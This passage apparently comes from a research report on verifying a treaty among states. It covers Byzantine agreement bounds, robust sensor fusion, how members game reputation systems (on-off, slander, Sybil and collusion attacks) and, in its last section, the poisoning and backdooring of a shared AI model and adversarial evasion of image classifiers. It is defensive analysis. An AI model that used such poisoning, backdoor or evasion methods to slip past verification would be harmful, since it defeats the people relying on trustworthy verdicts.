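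Even when the members agree on an option that an honest member voted for, it may not be the one with the most honest votes. In an example from Xu and colleagues, ten members choose among four options, and the seven honest ones cast three votes for option 0, two for option 1 and one each for options 2 and 3. Three liars vote for option 1, which wins by five votes to three even though more honest members chose option 0. Xu and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee that the honest members' favourite wins unless it leads by more than f honest votes. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) studies a weaker guarantee, that no option beats the winner by more than a set number of honest votes. According to Xu and colleagues, that number cannot be smaller than f.

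### Reports made of several numbers

For measurements, range validity usually makes more sense than honest-input validity. It accepts any value between the lowest and highest honest readings, and the number of possible values no longer matters. However, it is harder to satisfy when a report contains several numbers, as almost any report on a laboratory would.

An example from Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, shows why members cannot simply settle each number separately. Put in terms of the laboratory, three honest states estimate the probabilities that it is making vaccine, doing permitted research or doing prohibited work:

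| | Vaccine | Permitted research | Prohibited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Possible result with one liar | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each number in the last row lies within the honest range for its column, but the three add up to one half, so they are not a valid set of probabilities. Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Because the probabilities in each honest report add up to one, the probabilities in any weighted average of those reports do too.

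If each report contains d numbers, meeting this condition takes at least (d + 1)f + 1 members, and also at least the usual 3f + 1. For example, suppose three members each report two numbers, which can be drawn as a point on a map, and the three points form a triangle. Any one member may be lying, so the result must lie in the convex hull of every pair of reports. The hull of a pair is one side of the triangle, and no point lies on all three sides. With three numbers, four members can report the corners of a pyramid with triangular faces, and no point lies on all four faces.

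Having (d + 1)f + 1 members is enough, provided the group also meets the minimum of 3f + 1 needed for broadcast. The members first broadcast their reports, so that everyone holds the same list. Tverberg proved that this many reports, treated as points, can always be divided into f + 1 sets whose convex hulls share a point. The f liars' reports can fall in at most f of these sets, so at least one set contains only honest reports, and the shared point lies in its hull.

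Seven members can therefore tolerate two liars if each report has one or two numbers, one liar if it has three, four or five, and none if it has six. A report of ten numbers needs 12 members to withstand one liar and 23 to withstand two. If there is no limit on message delays, withstanding f liars with reports of d numbers takes (d + 2)f + 1 members, and the honest members' results agree only approximately. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) credits both bounds to Mendes, Herlihy, Vaidya and Garg.

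These numbers are discouraging for treaty reports, which may have hundreds of entries, but a designer can relax the condition. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026) requires only that results stay close to the smallest ball enclosing the honest reports, and the number of liars it tolerates no longer depends on d. The result may then fall outside the convex hull, so it might again be a set of probabilities that do not add up to one. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) needs only 3f + 1 members, whatever the value of d, but every input must first pass an external test, so the system is only as reliable as that test.

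### The mean and the median

When several members measure the same thing, they need a way to combine their readings. Suppose all seven states can measure how long G's fermenter ran. The five honest states report 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 days, while F and G both report 2.0.

The mean of the seven readings is 7.0 days, well below any honest state's measurement. The median, the middle reading when all seven are sorted, is 8.9 days. If the fermenter had belonged to a rival, F and G might have reported 1,000 days each to incriminate that rival. The mean would then have been about 292 days and the median 9.1.

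Statisticians measure this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push a method's result arbitrarily far from the truth. A single liar can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is one in seven here and would be one in a thousand in a group of a thousand. The median of seven readings has a breakdown point of four in seven. With three or fewer liars, the median always stays within the range of the honest readings.

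That range may still be wide. Suppose the treaty limits such runs to eight days, and the honest states, using poorer sensors, report 6, 7, 9, 11 and 12. Their median is 9, over the limit. If F and G each report 2, the median of all seven falls to 7, under the limit. The liars have changed the verdict without breaking the method in the statistical sense. According to Xu and colleagues, Stolz and a co-author concluded that no algorithm can guarantee finding the honest members' exact median when some members are faulty. More precise sensors limit the damage because the honest readings are closer together, so liars can't move the median as far.

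The members must also take the median of the same list, so they have to broadcast their readings first. Without signatures, seven members can tolerate only two liars during the broadcast, even though the median alone could tolerate three. Signatures and a reliable clock raise the broadcast's limit to three.

### Readings with a margin of error

Sensors have known margins of error, but a median treats each reading as a single number. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) has each sensor report an interval instead, such as "between 8 and 10 days". A correct sensor's interval always contains the true value, so if at most f of the n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method returns the range from the lowest to the highest point that lies in at least n − f intervals.

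Suppose four states measure the run and one of them may be lying. A reports 8 to 10 days, B reports 8.5 to 9.5, C reports 9 to 11 and G reports 1 to 3. Only values from 9 to 9.5 days lie in at least three of the intervals, so that range is the result, and it is more precise than any of the four readings. G's interval does not overlap the result, so G's reading must be false. Comparing messages could not have exposed this lie, because G gave every state the same false reading.

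The method does not always identify the liar. Suppose only three states measure the run. A reports 2 to 4 days, B reports 3.5 to 8.5 and C reports 8 to 10. A and C cannot both be right, but B's interval overlaps both of theirs. The method returns 3.5 to 8.5, and Marzullo notes that nobody can then tell whether A or C is wrong. Trusting whichever state has the better record would break the tie, but a liar could prepare for that. If no point lies in n − f intervals, more than f sensors must be wrong, and the members learn that they set f too low.

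How many liars the method withstands depends on what they can report:

- If fewer than half the sensors are wrong, the result is never wider than the widest interval that any sensor reported. This is a useful guarantee if the members can recognise and discard intervals that are implausibly wide.
- If a liar can report an interval of any width without being caught, fewer than one third of the sensors may be wrong. The result is then never wider than the interval of some honest sensor.
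- If a faulty sensor always reveals itself, for example by going silent, all but one may fail.

If one of three sensors lies, at least a third of the sensors are wrong but fewer than half. For example, A honestly reports 6 to 9 days and B honestly reports 8.5 to 12, while G reports 0 to 100. Every point from 6 to 12 lies in at least two of these intervals, so the result is 6 to 12 days. G has made the result wider than either honest report, but has not moved it beyond the range the honest sensors reported. If half or more of the sensors are wrong, the liars can make the result as wide as they like.

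This one-third limit has a different cause from the limit on agreement. In Marzullo's setting, all sensors report to a single program, so equivocation cannot occur, and the paper leaves agreement among several programs as a separate problem. Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, consider both problems together, examining how much disagreement faulty inputs can introduce under each method.

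Marzullo also allows for sensors that fail temporarily. In that case f must be at least the number of sensors that were wrong at any point in the period the readings come from. If F lies on Monday and G on Thursday, a system that combines a week's readings must tolerate two liars, even though only one lied at a time.

When the result is an interval, the members must also decide what counts as a violation. If the limit is 8 days and the result is 6 to 12 days, they could report a violation because part of the interval exceeds the limit, but this rule will sometimes accuse an innocent state. They could instead report only intervals that lie entirely above the limit, and sometimes miss a breach. Marzullo discusses the same choice for a pressure valve, and accepts that the valve may open unnecessarily because an explosion would be worse.

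### Sensors that measure different things

The states in the example would rarely have seven sensors measuring the same quantity. One sensor might record the electricity a laboratory uses, another the heat of its roof and a third the waste it discharges. Known physical relations connect these quantities, so a lie about one can still conflict with the others.

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out when such a system can recover the truth. They describe the physical system's condition as a list of numbers that changes over time according to known linear rules, and each sensor reads some combination of those numbers. An attacker controls s of the sensors and can make them report anything. A system is observable if its sensors' readings together are enough to determine its condition. Fawzi and colleagues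 prove that the true condition can always be recovered if and only if the system would remain observable after the removal of any 2s sensors.

The factor of two arises because two explanations can fit the readings equally well. Suppose only the electricity meter and the roof sensor respond when the fermenter runs. The meter indicates an idle building, while the roof sensor indicates a running fermenter. Either the building is idle and the roof sensor's reading is false, or the fermenter is running and the meter's reading is false. Each explanation requires one false reading, so members can't tell which is right. If the waste sensor also responds to the fermenter, one of the explanations requires two false readings, and members who know that at most one is false can reject it. In general, any difference between two possible conditions must show up in more than 2s sensors.

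Once the members know the true condition, they can calculate what every sensor should have reported and identify those whose reports were false. This may not show who is to blame, because Fawzi and colleagues count a sensor as corrupted even if an attacker only altered its signal in transit.

Observing for longer can help, because a sensor that misses the fermenter today may pick up its waste next week. But once the number of time steps reaches the number of variables that describe the system, further readings do not increase the number of liars that can be tolerated.

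The result assumes that the members know the physical rules exactly and that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same. It is computationally hard in general to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings, or to work out how many a given system can tolerate. A direct check may have to examine every subset of sensors: 128 subsets for seven sensors, but about a trillion for forty. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster recovery method, but it works only under a stricter condition.

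No system can correct errors in half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also show that "almost all" systems can correct errors in any number below half, or up to three sensors out of seven. A verification system is likely to be one of the exceptions. The result applies when the numbers in a system's equations are chosen without any special pattern, so that every part of the system eventually affects every sensor. Laboratories in different countries aren't connected in this way, so what G does in its fermenter never affects a sensor in B's laboratory.

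### Why the fraction that matters is local

For the truth of a report, then, the relevant number is how many members can see the event, and the size of the whole group does not matter. Suppose k members have sensors that respond to an event, and each sensor gives a clear answer:

| Members who can see the event (k) | Liars among them who cannot avoid contradicting an honest reading | Liars among them whom the honest readings can outvote |
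|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

The middle column gives the number of liars that still leaves one honest witness. If that witness contradicts the others, the group knows that something is wrong, which may be enough to justify an inspection. But a liar can also create a contradiction by disputing a true report. To determine which report is true from the readings alone, the group needs an honest majority among the witnesses, as the last column shows.

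If three members witness an event, the majority account will still be true if one of them lies, whether the group has seven members or seven hundred. But if one of the three is the state that committed the breach, it only has to bribe one other witness to outvote the third. In a network of a hundred states where each site has three witnesses, two dishonest states can therefore hide a breach, even though they are 2 per cent of the members, far below the third that an agreement protocol can withstand.

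The table counts members, not devices. Ten sensors that G owns and operates in its laboratory count as one, because G can falsify all ten. A sensor that G hosts but cannot alter would count separately, which is why the IAEA's own measurements are valuable.

To outvote any two liars, the seven states would need five witnesses at every site. With one site in each state, that means 35 pairings of a witness with a site, compared with seven if each state watches only itself. Each state would also have to accept sensors controlled by four others. In the example, most sensors are in their owners' laboratories, so most events have only one witness, and a state that tells everyone the same lie about such an event faces no contradiction.

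## Reputation scores and how members game them

When only one member can observe an event, a false report about it goes unchallenged at the time. But other members can check some of that member's other reports, for example when a neighbour's sensor covers the same site. A reputation score is computed from the results of these checks and sets how much weight all of the member's reports get, including those nobody can check. This method assumes that a member who is honest when others can check its reports will also be honest when they can't.

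### Why valid keys do not expose a liar

Much of the research on these scores concerns wireless sensor networks, in which hundreds or thousands of cheap devices, often unattended, monitor a battlefield, a forest or a volcano. *Trust and Reputation Systems for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Román, Fernández-Gago and López, 2009) explains that, because of the cost, manufacturers rarely make these devices tamper-resistant, so a skilled attacker who takes one can extract its secret keys.

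Ganeriwal and Srivastava (2004), in *Trustworthy Sensor Networks*, argue that cryptography alone cannot deal with a captured device, because the device can sign false data with a valid key. Sen (2010), in *An Efficient Security Mechanism for High-Integrity Wireless Sensor Networks*, gives the example of a soldier who asks the network where the enemy is. A captured sensor could send the soldier a false answer because it is still a legitimate member of the network. A treaty member can do the same from the start, since it already owns the keys it would use to sign false data.

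Sensors can also give wrong readings without being malicious. Ganeriwal and Srivastava mention mud falling on a temperature sensor, and an attacker placing a heat source next to one. Their framework treats faulty and malicious devices alike, since both harm the network equally. This is reasonable for the muddy sensor, but an honest sensor next to a heat source would lose reputation because of what the attacker did.

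### The beta score

In Ganeriwal and Srivastava's framework, each sensor runs a "watchdog" program that classifies its neighbours' actions as cooperative or uncooperative. The sensor summarises each neighbour's record as a probability distribution, takes the distribution's expected value as its trust in that neighbour, and cooperates only if the trust is above a threshold. For the distribution they adapted the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail had developed for electronic markets, according to Momani and Challa (2010), in *Survey of Trust Models in Different Network Domains*. With this distribution, the expected value is:

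score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of reports that passed and failed a check. A member with no record scores 1/2. The member's first report raises the score to 2/3 if it passes and lowers it to 1/3 if it fails. The longer the record, the less each new report changes the score.

Prost (2026) notes in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that the beta system also has a forgetting factor. Each time a new report arrives, the system multiplies the old counts by a number below one, such as 0.9, so that recent conduct carries more weight.

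Members can also tell one another what they have observed. Ganeriwal and Srivastava call this second-hand information, and warn that without it a sensor might need a very long time to form a judgement. A cautious member gives such information less weight if the member sharing it has a low score. Suppose A has checked eight of G's reports and found them all good, giving G a score of 0.9 with A. C then tells A that it has seen two good reports from G and six bad ones. If C's own score is 0.9, A can multiply C's counts by 0.9 before adding them to its own, and G's score falls to 0.63. If C's score were only 0.3, G's score would fall to 0.77.

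### Thirty reports from G

Suppose other members can check 30 of G's reports. The first 20 are true, the next 5 are false and the last 5 are true.

| After report | Good and bad reports so far | Score without forgetting | Score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 20 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 20 and 5 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 25 and 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

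If the members ignore anyone who scores below 0.6, they never ignore G under the plain formula, because its 20 true reports outweigh its five lies. With forgetting, G falls below the threshold by its fifth lie, but two more true reports raise its score back to 0.62.

A report is marked "bad" in the table only if somebody recognised it as false. *A Robust Trust Establishment Scheme for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Ishmanov, Kim and Nam, 2015) explicitly assumes a way of telling good behaviour from bad. If G lies about a fermenter that only G can see, the lie doesn't lower its score. A careless system might even count the lie as a good report because nothing contradicted it.

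### Alternating good and bad conduct

Because G's score recovers so quickly, G can lie for a while, behave well until the score is restored, and then lie again. Researchers call this an on-off attack. It violates the assumption behind reputation scores, that past conduct predicts future conduct.

A reputation system needs to let members regain trust, because honest sensors sometimes fail too. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, found that existing schemes for doing this could not distinguish temporary errors from attacks disguised as errors. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* proposes countering these attacks by lowering a member's score for its history of misbehaviour as well as for its latest acts.

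Ishmanov and colleagues measure how often a member misbehaves separately from how badly. They divide time into periods and calculate two figures over the most recent ones. Severity is the highest rate of bad acts in any period, after discounting older periods. Frequency is the share of periods in which the rate exceeded a tolerated level. In their simulations, trust is then:

- 1 − severity, if severity is greater than frequency
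- 0.7 × (1 − frequency) + 0.3 × (1 − severity), otherwise

Suppose G lies in three of its ten reports every week for three weeks. Its severity is 0.3, so a method based only on severity would give it a trust of 0.7, above the paper's threshold of 0.6. But because G lies every week, its frequency is 1 and its trust is only 0.21.

The drawback is more false alarms. If the tolerated rate is one wrong reading in ten, an honest state whose poor sensor gives two wrong readings in ten each week would also have a frequency of 1 and a trust of 0.24. Raising the tolerated rate to two in ten would clear that state, but it would also let G lie in two of every ten reports indefinitely.

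Ishmanov and colleagues simulated the behaviour of one node over 100 evaluations and compared their method with two earlier ones. They used three on-off patterns that average about three bad acts per period:

| Share of periods with an attack | Bad acts in each of those periods |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 4 to 6 |
| 40 per cent | 6 to 9 |
| 20 per cent | 12 to 18 |

The earlier methods detected few of the frequent, mild attacks and did better when attacks were rare and heavy. The new method's detection rate was similar for all three patterns and higher than the others' for two of them. It generally raised more false alarms than the other methods, with two in 100 evaluations of a node that behaved well at least 90 per cent of the time. In the on-off tests, the new method had a memory of ten periods and the others had three, so some of the improvement may come from the longer memory.

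### A long honest record and one decisive lie

A more patient member would report truthfully for years instead of alternating, then lie once when the lie mattered most. This exploits a different assumption, that all reports are equally important. The formula gives a true reading from an idle warehouse the same weight as a false one about a weapons laboratory.

Suppose members A, B, C and G all have sensors near one site, and other members have checked 98 reports from each. G used excellent equipment and all 98 of its reports were good, so its score is 99/100. A, B and C are honest but have cheaper sensors, and each had 79 good reports and 19 bad, for a score of 80/100. A, B and C now report that prohibited work took place at the site, and G reports that it didn't.

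How much G's record helps depends on how the system turns scores into weights. If each member's weight is its score, G has 0.99 against a combined 2.40 for A, B and C, and loses. When errors are independent, though, the statistically best way to combine yes-or-no reports is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(score / (1 − score)). Under that rule, G's weight is ln 99, or 4.60, while A, B and C have ln 4 each, or 4.16 in total, so G outvotes all three.

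If the members later discover the lie, G's score falls from 0.990 to 0.980, and it still has nearly three times the weight of any other witness. A forgetting factor of 0.9 would have kept G from outweighing the other three combined, because it limits any member's credit to about ten reports. G's weight could then not exceed 2.40, while the other three would have about 3.30 together. But G would still outweigh any two of them, and forgetting also lets a liar recover quickly. A designer could instead cap every member's weight, but the system would then make less use of members that really are more accurate.

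*Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar, 2025) tested patient attackers in a simulated network of 16 devices, about five of them malicious. The network used beta scores to choose devices for its decision-making committee, and machine-learning agents adjusted the committee's size to limit the attackers' influence. The researchers measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 when a system finds every malicious device and accuses no honest one.

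All three kinds of learning agent reached an F1 of 1.00 against devices that equivocated. Against "sleepers", which behaved perfectly for 25 rounds and then attacked together, F1 fell to between 0.11 and 0.16. F1 could be even lower in practice, because during training the agents received the ratio of honest to malicious devices, which no real operator would know. *RCoD*, a 2025 scheme for combining data from volunteers' mobile devices, describes the same strategy of building a high reputation before injecting false data.

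### Slander and mutual praise

When members share their observations of one another, a liar can raise or lower reputation scores without submitting any false sensor readings. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) distinguishes collusive slandering, in which several members attack another's reputation, from collusive boosting, in which they raise one another's. Both violate the assumption that members describe one another's conduct honestly. Boosting also works because systems tend to treat each endorsement as an independent observation.

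Weighting second-hand reports by the reporter's score does not stop a slanderer with a good record. Suppose member A has seen eight good reports from member B and no bad ones. Members F and G each have a score of 0.9, and each claims to have caught B in ten lies. A weights these 20 claims by 0.9 and adds 18 bad reports to B's record, which lowers B's score from 0.90 to 0.32.

The simplest defence is to ignore other members' reports. Ishmanov and colleagues do this, but a member that relies only on its own observations learns slowly, and learns nothing about sites it cannot see. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003) proposed a middle course for mobile networks. Each member keeps two ratings of every other member, one for its behaviour and one for the reliability of its reports. It accepts a report only if it is compatible with the rating it already holds of the member described, and otherwise lowers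 its trust in the reporter. A would then reject F's and G's reports about B. But A might also reject the first honest warning about G, if G had built up a good record.

Another approach is to penalise members for making accusations. Prost notes that the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow deducts a reputation point from anyone who votes an answer down. This discourages frivolous criticism, but members are often too reluctant to criticise in the first place. Feedback on the auction site eBay was overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, and Prost cites fear of retaliation as a cause of such bias. States that expect to need one another's votes would probably be at least as cautious.

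A system can counter mutual praise by looking for pairs of members that support each other unusually often. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network whose nodes are AI models that rank one another's answers. The network reduces a node's weight exponentially once its agreement with another node exceeds about 1.2 times the expected level. If the expected level were 0.5 and two nodes agreed at a rate of 0.9, the mildest typical setting would cut their weight to about 5 per cent of its original value. In a verification system, honest members also agree with one another, particularly neighbours whose sensors watch the same site, so the penalty could fall on the only two members that witnessed a breach.

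### New names and extra names

A bad score harms a member only while the member keeps the same identity. A member with 10 good reports and 20 bad ones scores 0.34, but under a new name it would start again at 0.50. Researchers use the term "whitewashing" for changing identity to escape a bad score. Treaty states can hardly do this, but a company can re-register, an operator can replace a sensor, and the owner of an AI agent can start a new one.

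The obvious remedy is to give newcomers the lowest possible reputation, as an early rating system called Sporas did, so that members gain nothing by changing identity. This disadvantages honest newcomers, whose reports count for little until they have built up a record. Prost reports that Friedman and Resnick showed this inefficiency is unavoidable where participants can easily get new names, unless each participant gets one free name that it cannot replace. They also showed how to issue such names with standard cryptography. Members of a verification system could agree to issue names this way, although they would need someone to confirm that an applicant doesn't already have one.

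In a Sybil attack, one party uses many names at once. Limits on the fraction of dishonest members assume that each of the n members is a separate party, and the attack breaks that assumption. Suppose the seven members are companies and only G is dishonest. If G enrols three front companies, the group has ten members, four of them dishonest. An agreement protocol that tolerates fewer than a third dishonest members could withstand two liars among the original seven, but four among ten exceeds its limit.

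Prost cites two results that limit the possible defences. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who gave them, so an attacker can create fake members that rate one another exactly as the honest members do and receive the same scores.

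Cheng and Friedman also found that some asymmetric functions do resist the attack. These functions treat particular members differently, for example by measuring trust outwards from a few members known to be honest. SybilRank, which starts from trusted members, relies on fake accounts having few links to honest ones. Schoenebeck and colleagues found that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat such methods. In a treaty, choosing the trusted members would be a political problem, since each state would presumably nominate itself and its allies.

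States have an easier solution, because governments already recognise one another and can list the members in the treaty. That list settles who has a vote, but it doesn't show who controls a laboratory, a supplier or a sensor operator. If a state secretly owns three companies that report on its sites, the system will treat their matching reports as independent corroboration.

MagMell, Prost's own design for scientific publishing, is meant to withstand several attacks at once. It computes several separate reputation signals for each member and uses the lowest as the member's score. A verification system might score G at 0.9 for agreement with neighbours' sensors, 0.6 for agreement with trade records and 0.95 for other members' ratings. G's overall score would be 0.6, and praise from F could not raise it. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities and collusion rings lost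 rank once they grew beyond a small scale. However, honest members' ranks matched the quality of their work less closely, because one weak signal was enough to lower them. Prost also found that the system could rarely settle whether criticism was justified, because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

### Weights computed from the readings

A system can work out which sensors are reliable from their readings, without using ratings. Iterative filtering starts by averaging all the sensors' readings with equal weight. It then gives more weight to sensors whose readings are closer to that average, calculates a new weighted average, and repeats until the result stops changing.

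In the earlier fermenter example, five honest states reported between 8.8 and 9.2 days, and F and G pulled the plain average down to 7.0 by reporting 2.0. If each report is weighted by one divided by its squared distance from the previous average, the result rises to 8.57 in the first round and 8.90 in the second, by which point F and G have lost almost all their influence.

Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues (2013), in *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks*, found a way to defeat this. Some of the colluders report extreme values to shift the first average, and one reports exactly that shifted average. The method then treats that last colluder as the most accurate sensor. In the fermenter example, F reports 2.0 and G reports 7.83, which is the average of the other six readings and therefore also of all seven. G's distance from the average is zero, so it gets practically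 all the weight and the result stays at 7.83 days. If the treaty limit is eight days, the two colluders have hidden a breach that the five honest states measured correctly. The median of the same readings is 8.9 days, which is above that limit.

Rezvani and colleagues demonstrated a collusion attack on temperature readings from ten sensors. Seven honest sensors reported between 19.4 and 20.4 degrees. Two colluders reported 13.2 and 13.6, and a third reported 18.45, which became the final result even though it was lower than every honest reading. The third colluder would need to know or guess what the others will report, so requiring all members to commit to their readings before seeing anyone else's would make the attack harder.

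The researchers' remedy is to replace the equal starting weights with weights based on each sensor's estimated errors. They compare every pair of sensors over many readings to estimate how large and how variable each sensor's errors are. They then test whether those errors follow a bell curve, as ordinary random noise does, and discard sensors that fail. A colluder that must stay close to a false average tends to fail this test.

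The simulations used 20 sensors with 400 readings each and up to eight colluders. Against the new attack, the test caught every colluder, and about 97 per cent of the sensors it flagged were colluders. With no attackers present, it wrongly flagged about 1 to 5 per cent of sensors, depending on the settings. The method assumes that the computer combining the readings can be trusted and that ordinary errors roughly follow a bell curve. It also needs long series of readings, which a treaty that collects annual reports would not have. Attackers who knew about the test could try adding realistic noise to their false readings, though this would somewhat reduce their influence.

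### What the simulations tested

Other recent simulations have varied the number of attackers. In *Trust Attacks and Defense in the Social Internet of Things*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025) simulated seven attacks, including slander, mutual praise, on-off behaviour and whitewashing, on a network of devices that choose one another's services by reputation. The rate of successful services fell further as the share of attackers rose, but recovered after the system blacklisted them. *Towards Tamper-Proof Trust Evaluation of Internet of Things Nodes Leveraging IOTA Ledger* reports that a system storing its scores on a shared ledger identified up to 89 per cent of attackers when there were 5 to 15, and up to 95 per cent when there were 20 to 30. A ledger prevents anyone from rewriting old scores, but the original ratings may still be false.

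| Study | Dishonest share simulated | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ishmanov and colleagues | One node at a time | Steadier detection of on-off attacks, with more false alarms |
| Rezvani and colleagues | Up to 8 of 20 (40 per cent) | Found all colluders using the new attack |
| Padia and colleagues | About 5 of 16 (30 per cent) | Perfect detection of equivocation, very poor detection of sleepers |
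| Zhang and colleagues | 10 to 50 per cent | Service worsened with more attackers, then recovered after blacklisting |

The proof of the one-third limit for agreement covers anything the liars might do, whereas a simulation covers only the attacks programmed into it, so none of these percentages is a guaranteed limit. Rezvani and colleagues' success with 40 per cent colluders doesn't show that their method is safe against other attacks by 40 per cent of members, or even by 10 per cent. In Padia and colleagues' results, detection ranged from perfect to almost none for the same share of malicious devices, depending on the attack. For reputation scores in general, no fraction of dishonest members is known to be safe against every strategy, because a member that has behaved perfectly so far has the same record whether or not it plans to lie.

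### Votes weighted by reputation

The seven states might also use reputation to decide how much each vote counts. The quorum argument still holds if the members add up weights instead of counting votes. When messages can be late, the vote is therefore reliable only if the dishonest members hold less than one third of the total weight, however many of them there are.

Weighting helps when the scores reflect who is honest. Suppose three of the seven states have repeatedly been caught lying and score 0.3 each, while the four honest states score 0.9 each. The liars have 0.9 of a total weight of 4.5, or 20 per cent, so the group can tolerate all three, whereas with equal votes it could tolerate only two.

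Weighting votes by reputation does harm when liars have patiently built up high scores. If F and G each score 0.95 and the five honest states, which have poorer sensors, each score 0.75, the two liars hold 1.9 of a total weight of 5.65, or 33.6 per cent. That is just over the one-third limit. Equal votes would have kept the group safe, because the liars are only two of its seven members.

The members must also use the same weights, or they may disagree about whether a proposal has reached its quorum. In Ganeriwal and Srivastava's framework, each sensor keeps its own scores for the others, which works for deciding whom to believe but not for counting votes. In MagMell, every participant calculates the scores from one shared log of events. An agreement protocol among 3f + 1 validators, of which at most f may be dishonest, maintains that log, and the protocol has to work before anyone has a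 score.

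## Poisoned training data in a common pool

Agreement protocols and reputation scores deal with the readings and votes that members send while the system is running. But the shared AI model's judgement also depends on the examples it learned from. Suppose the seven states put all their labelled sensor records into one pool and ignore who supplied which. A record from G then counts as much as a record from A, and G gains influence just by supplying more.

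### What the poisoner wants

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, distinguishes several aims that a poisoner may have. In the example they would look like this:

| Kind of poisoning | What G would gain | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A model so unreliable that the members stop using it | Large |
| Targeted | A verdict of "permitted" for one particular laboratory | Almost none |
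| Subpopulation | Wrong verdicts about a whole group of cases, such as all of B's laboratories | Small if the group is small |
| Backdoor | A verdict of "permitted" whenever a record contains a cue that G chose | Almost none while the cue is absent |

Availability poisoning is the easiest to carry out, but the members would soon notice it. In the other cases, the model can still score high on clean test data and pass every routine check. G does not need false labels, because some methods subtly change a record's content and leave its label correct.

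G could also leave the training data alone and alter the finished model's inputs. Wendt's *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls this "evasion" and uses "subversion" for attacks on a model during its creation. Sandia has demonstrated evasion on the kinds of images that nuclear inspectors use. In *Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022), a model correctly recognised a photograph of a cooling tower but failed to recognise it after a nearly invisible change to the photograph.

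In *Deep Deception*, a separate report with the same main title, Farley and Katinas altered images of the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment. A highly accurate model misclassified every altered image, although the changes were invisible to the human eye. Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a method for detecting such alterations. The model's training was sound, so clean training data would not have prevented these errors. A sealed camera that signs its pictures would stop a state from altering them afterwards, but it would not repair a model that had learned from false records.

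### A limit on accuracy

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied how accurate a model can be when some of its training examples are malicious. In their setting, each example has a probability η of coming from an adversary who knows the correct rule and has unlimited computing power. They proved that for almost any family of rules, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below η/(1 − η).

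A small pool shows why. Suppose the members already know that large fermenter runs are prohibited and small ones permitted. There are also two rarer kinds, night runs and weekend runs. One of these is prohibited and the other permitted, and the model has to learn which from 200 records, 20 of which are false:

| Kind of run | Records labelled "prohibited" | Records labelled "permitted" |
|---|---|---|
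| Large | 80 | 0 |
| Small | 0 | 80 |
| Night | 10 | 10 |
| Weekend | 10 | 10 |

If night runs are the prohibited kind, G supplied the ten night records labelled "permitted" and the ten weekend records labelled "prohibited". If weekend runs are the prohibited kind, G supplied the ten night records labelled "prohibited" and the ten weekend records labelled "permitted". The pool is the same in both cases, so no learning method can distinguish the two cases.

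Suppose the model treats night runs as prohibited and weekend runs as permitted. If the reverse is true, it misses 10 of the 90 real violations and wrongly flags 10 of the 90 permitted runs. A model that treats both kinds as prohibited misses no violations, but it always wrongly flags 10 of the 90 permitted runs. Whichever fixed answers the model gives, it may be wrong about one in nine violations, one in nine permitted runs, or both. This matches the formula, which gives 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A larger pool would not help, because all the numbers in the table would grow in proportion.

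If G supplies one seventh of the pool and falsifies all of it, the members cannot guarantee an error rate below one in six. If F does the same, that limit rises to two in five. If liars supply half the pool, the members cannot guarantee any error rate. To guarantee an error rate below 1 per cent, they must keep false records below about 1 per cent of the pool.

These figures assume the mix of cases that suits the adversary best, so a real system may do better. Kearns and Li also show that a learner can come close to the limit. With finitely many possible rules and enough data, choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest records keeps the error rate below four times the share of false records, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing. Honest mistakes do much less harm. Kearns and Li cite work by Angluin and Laird showing that, for some families of rules, a learner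 can tolerate random labelling errors in nearly half the examples.

A treaty pool is also vulnerable because states will supply many records of permitted work and few, if any, of prohibited work. Kearns and Li prove that learning from only one class of examples can tolerate a far smaller share of malicious ones. If the rule to be learned requires certain yes-or-no features, out of a list of n, to be present or absent, that share must be less than ε/(n − 1) to keep the error rate below ε. With 21 features and a target error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is one record in 200. The general limit for learning from both classes would be one in eleven.

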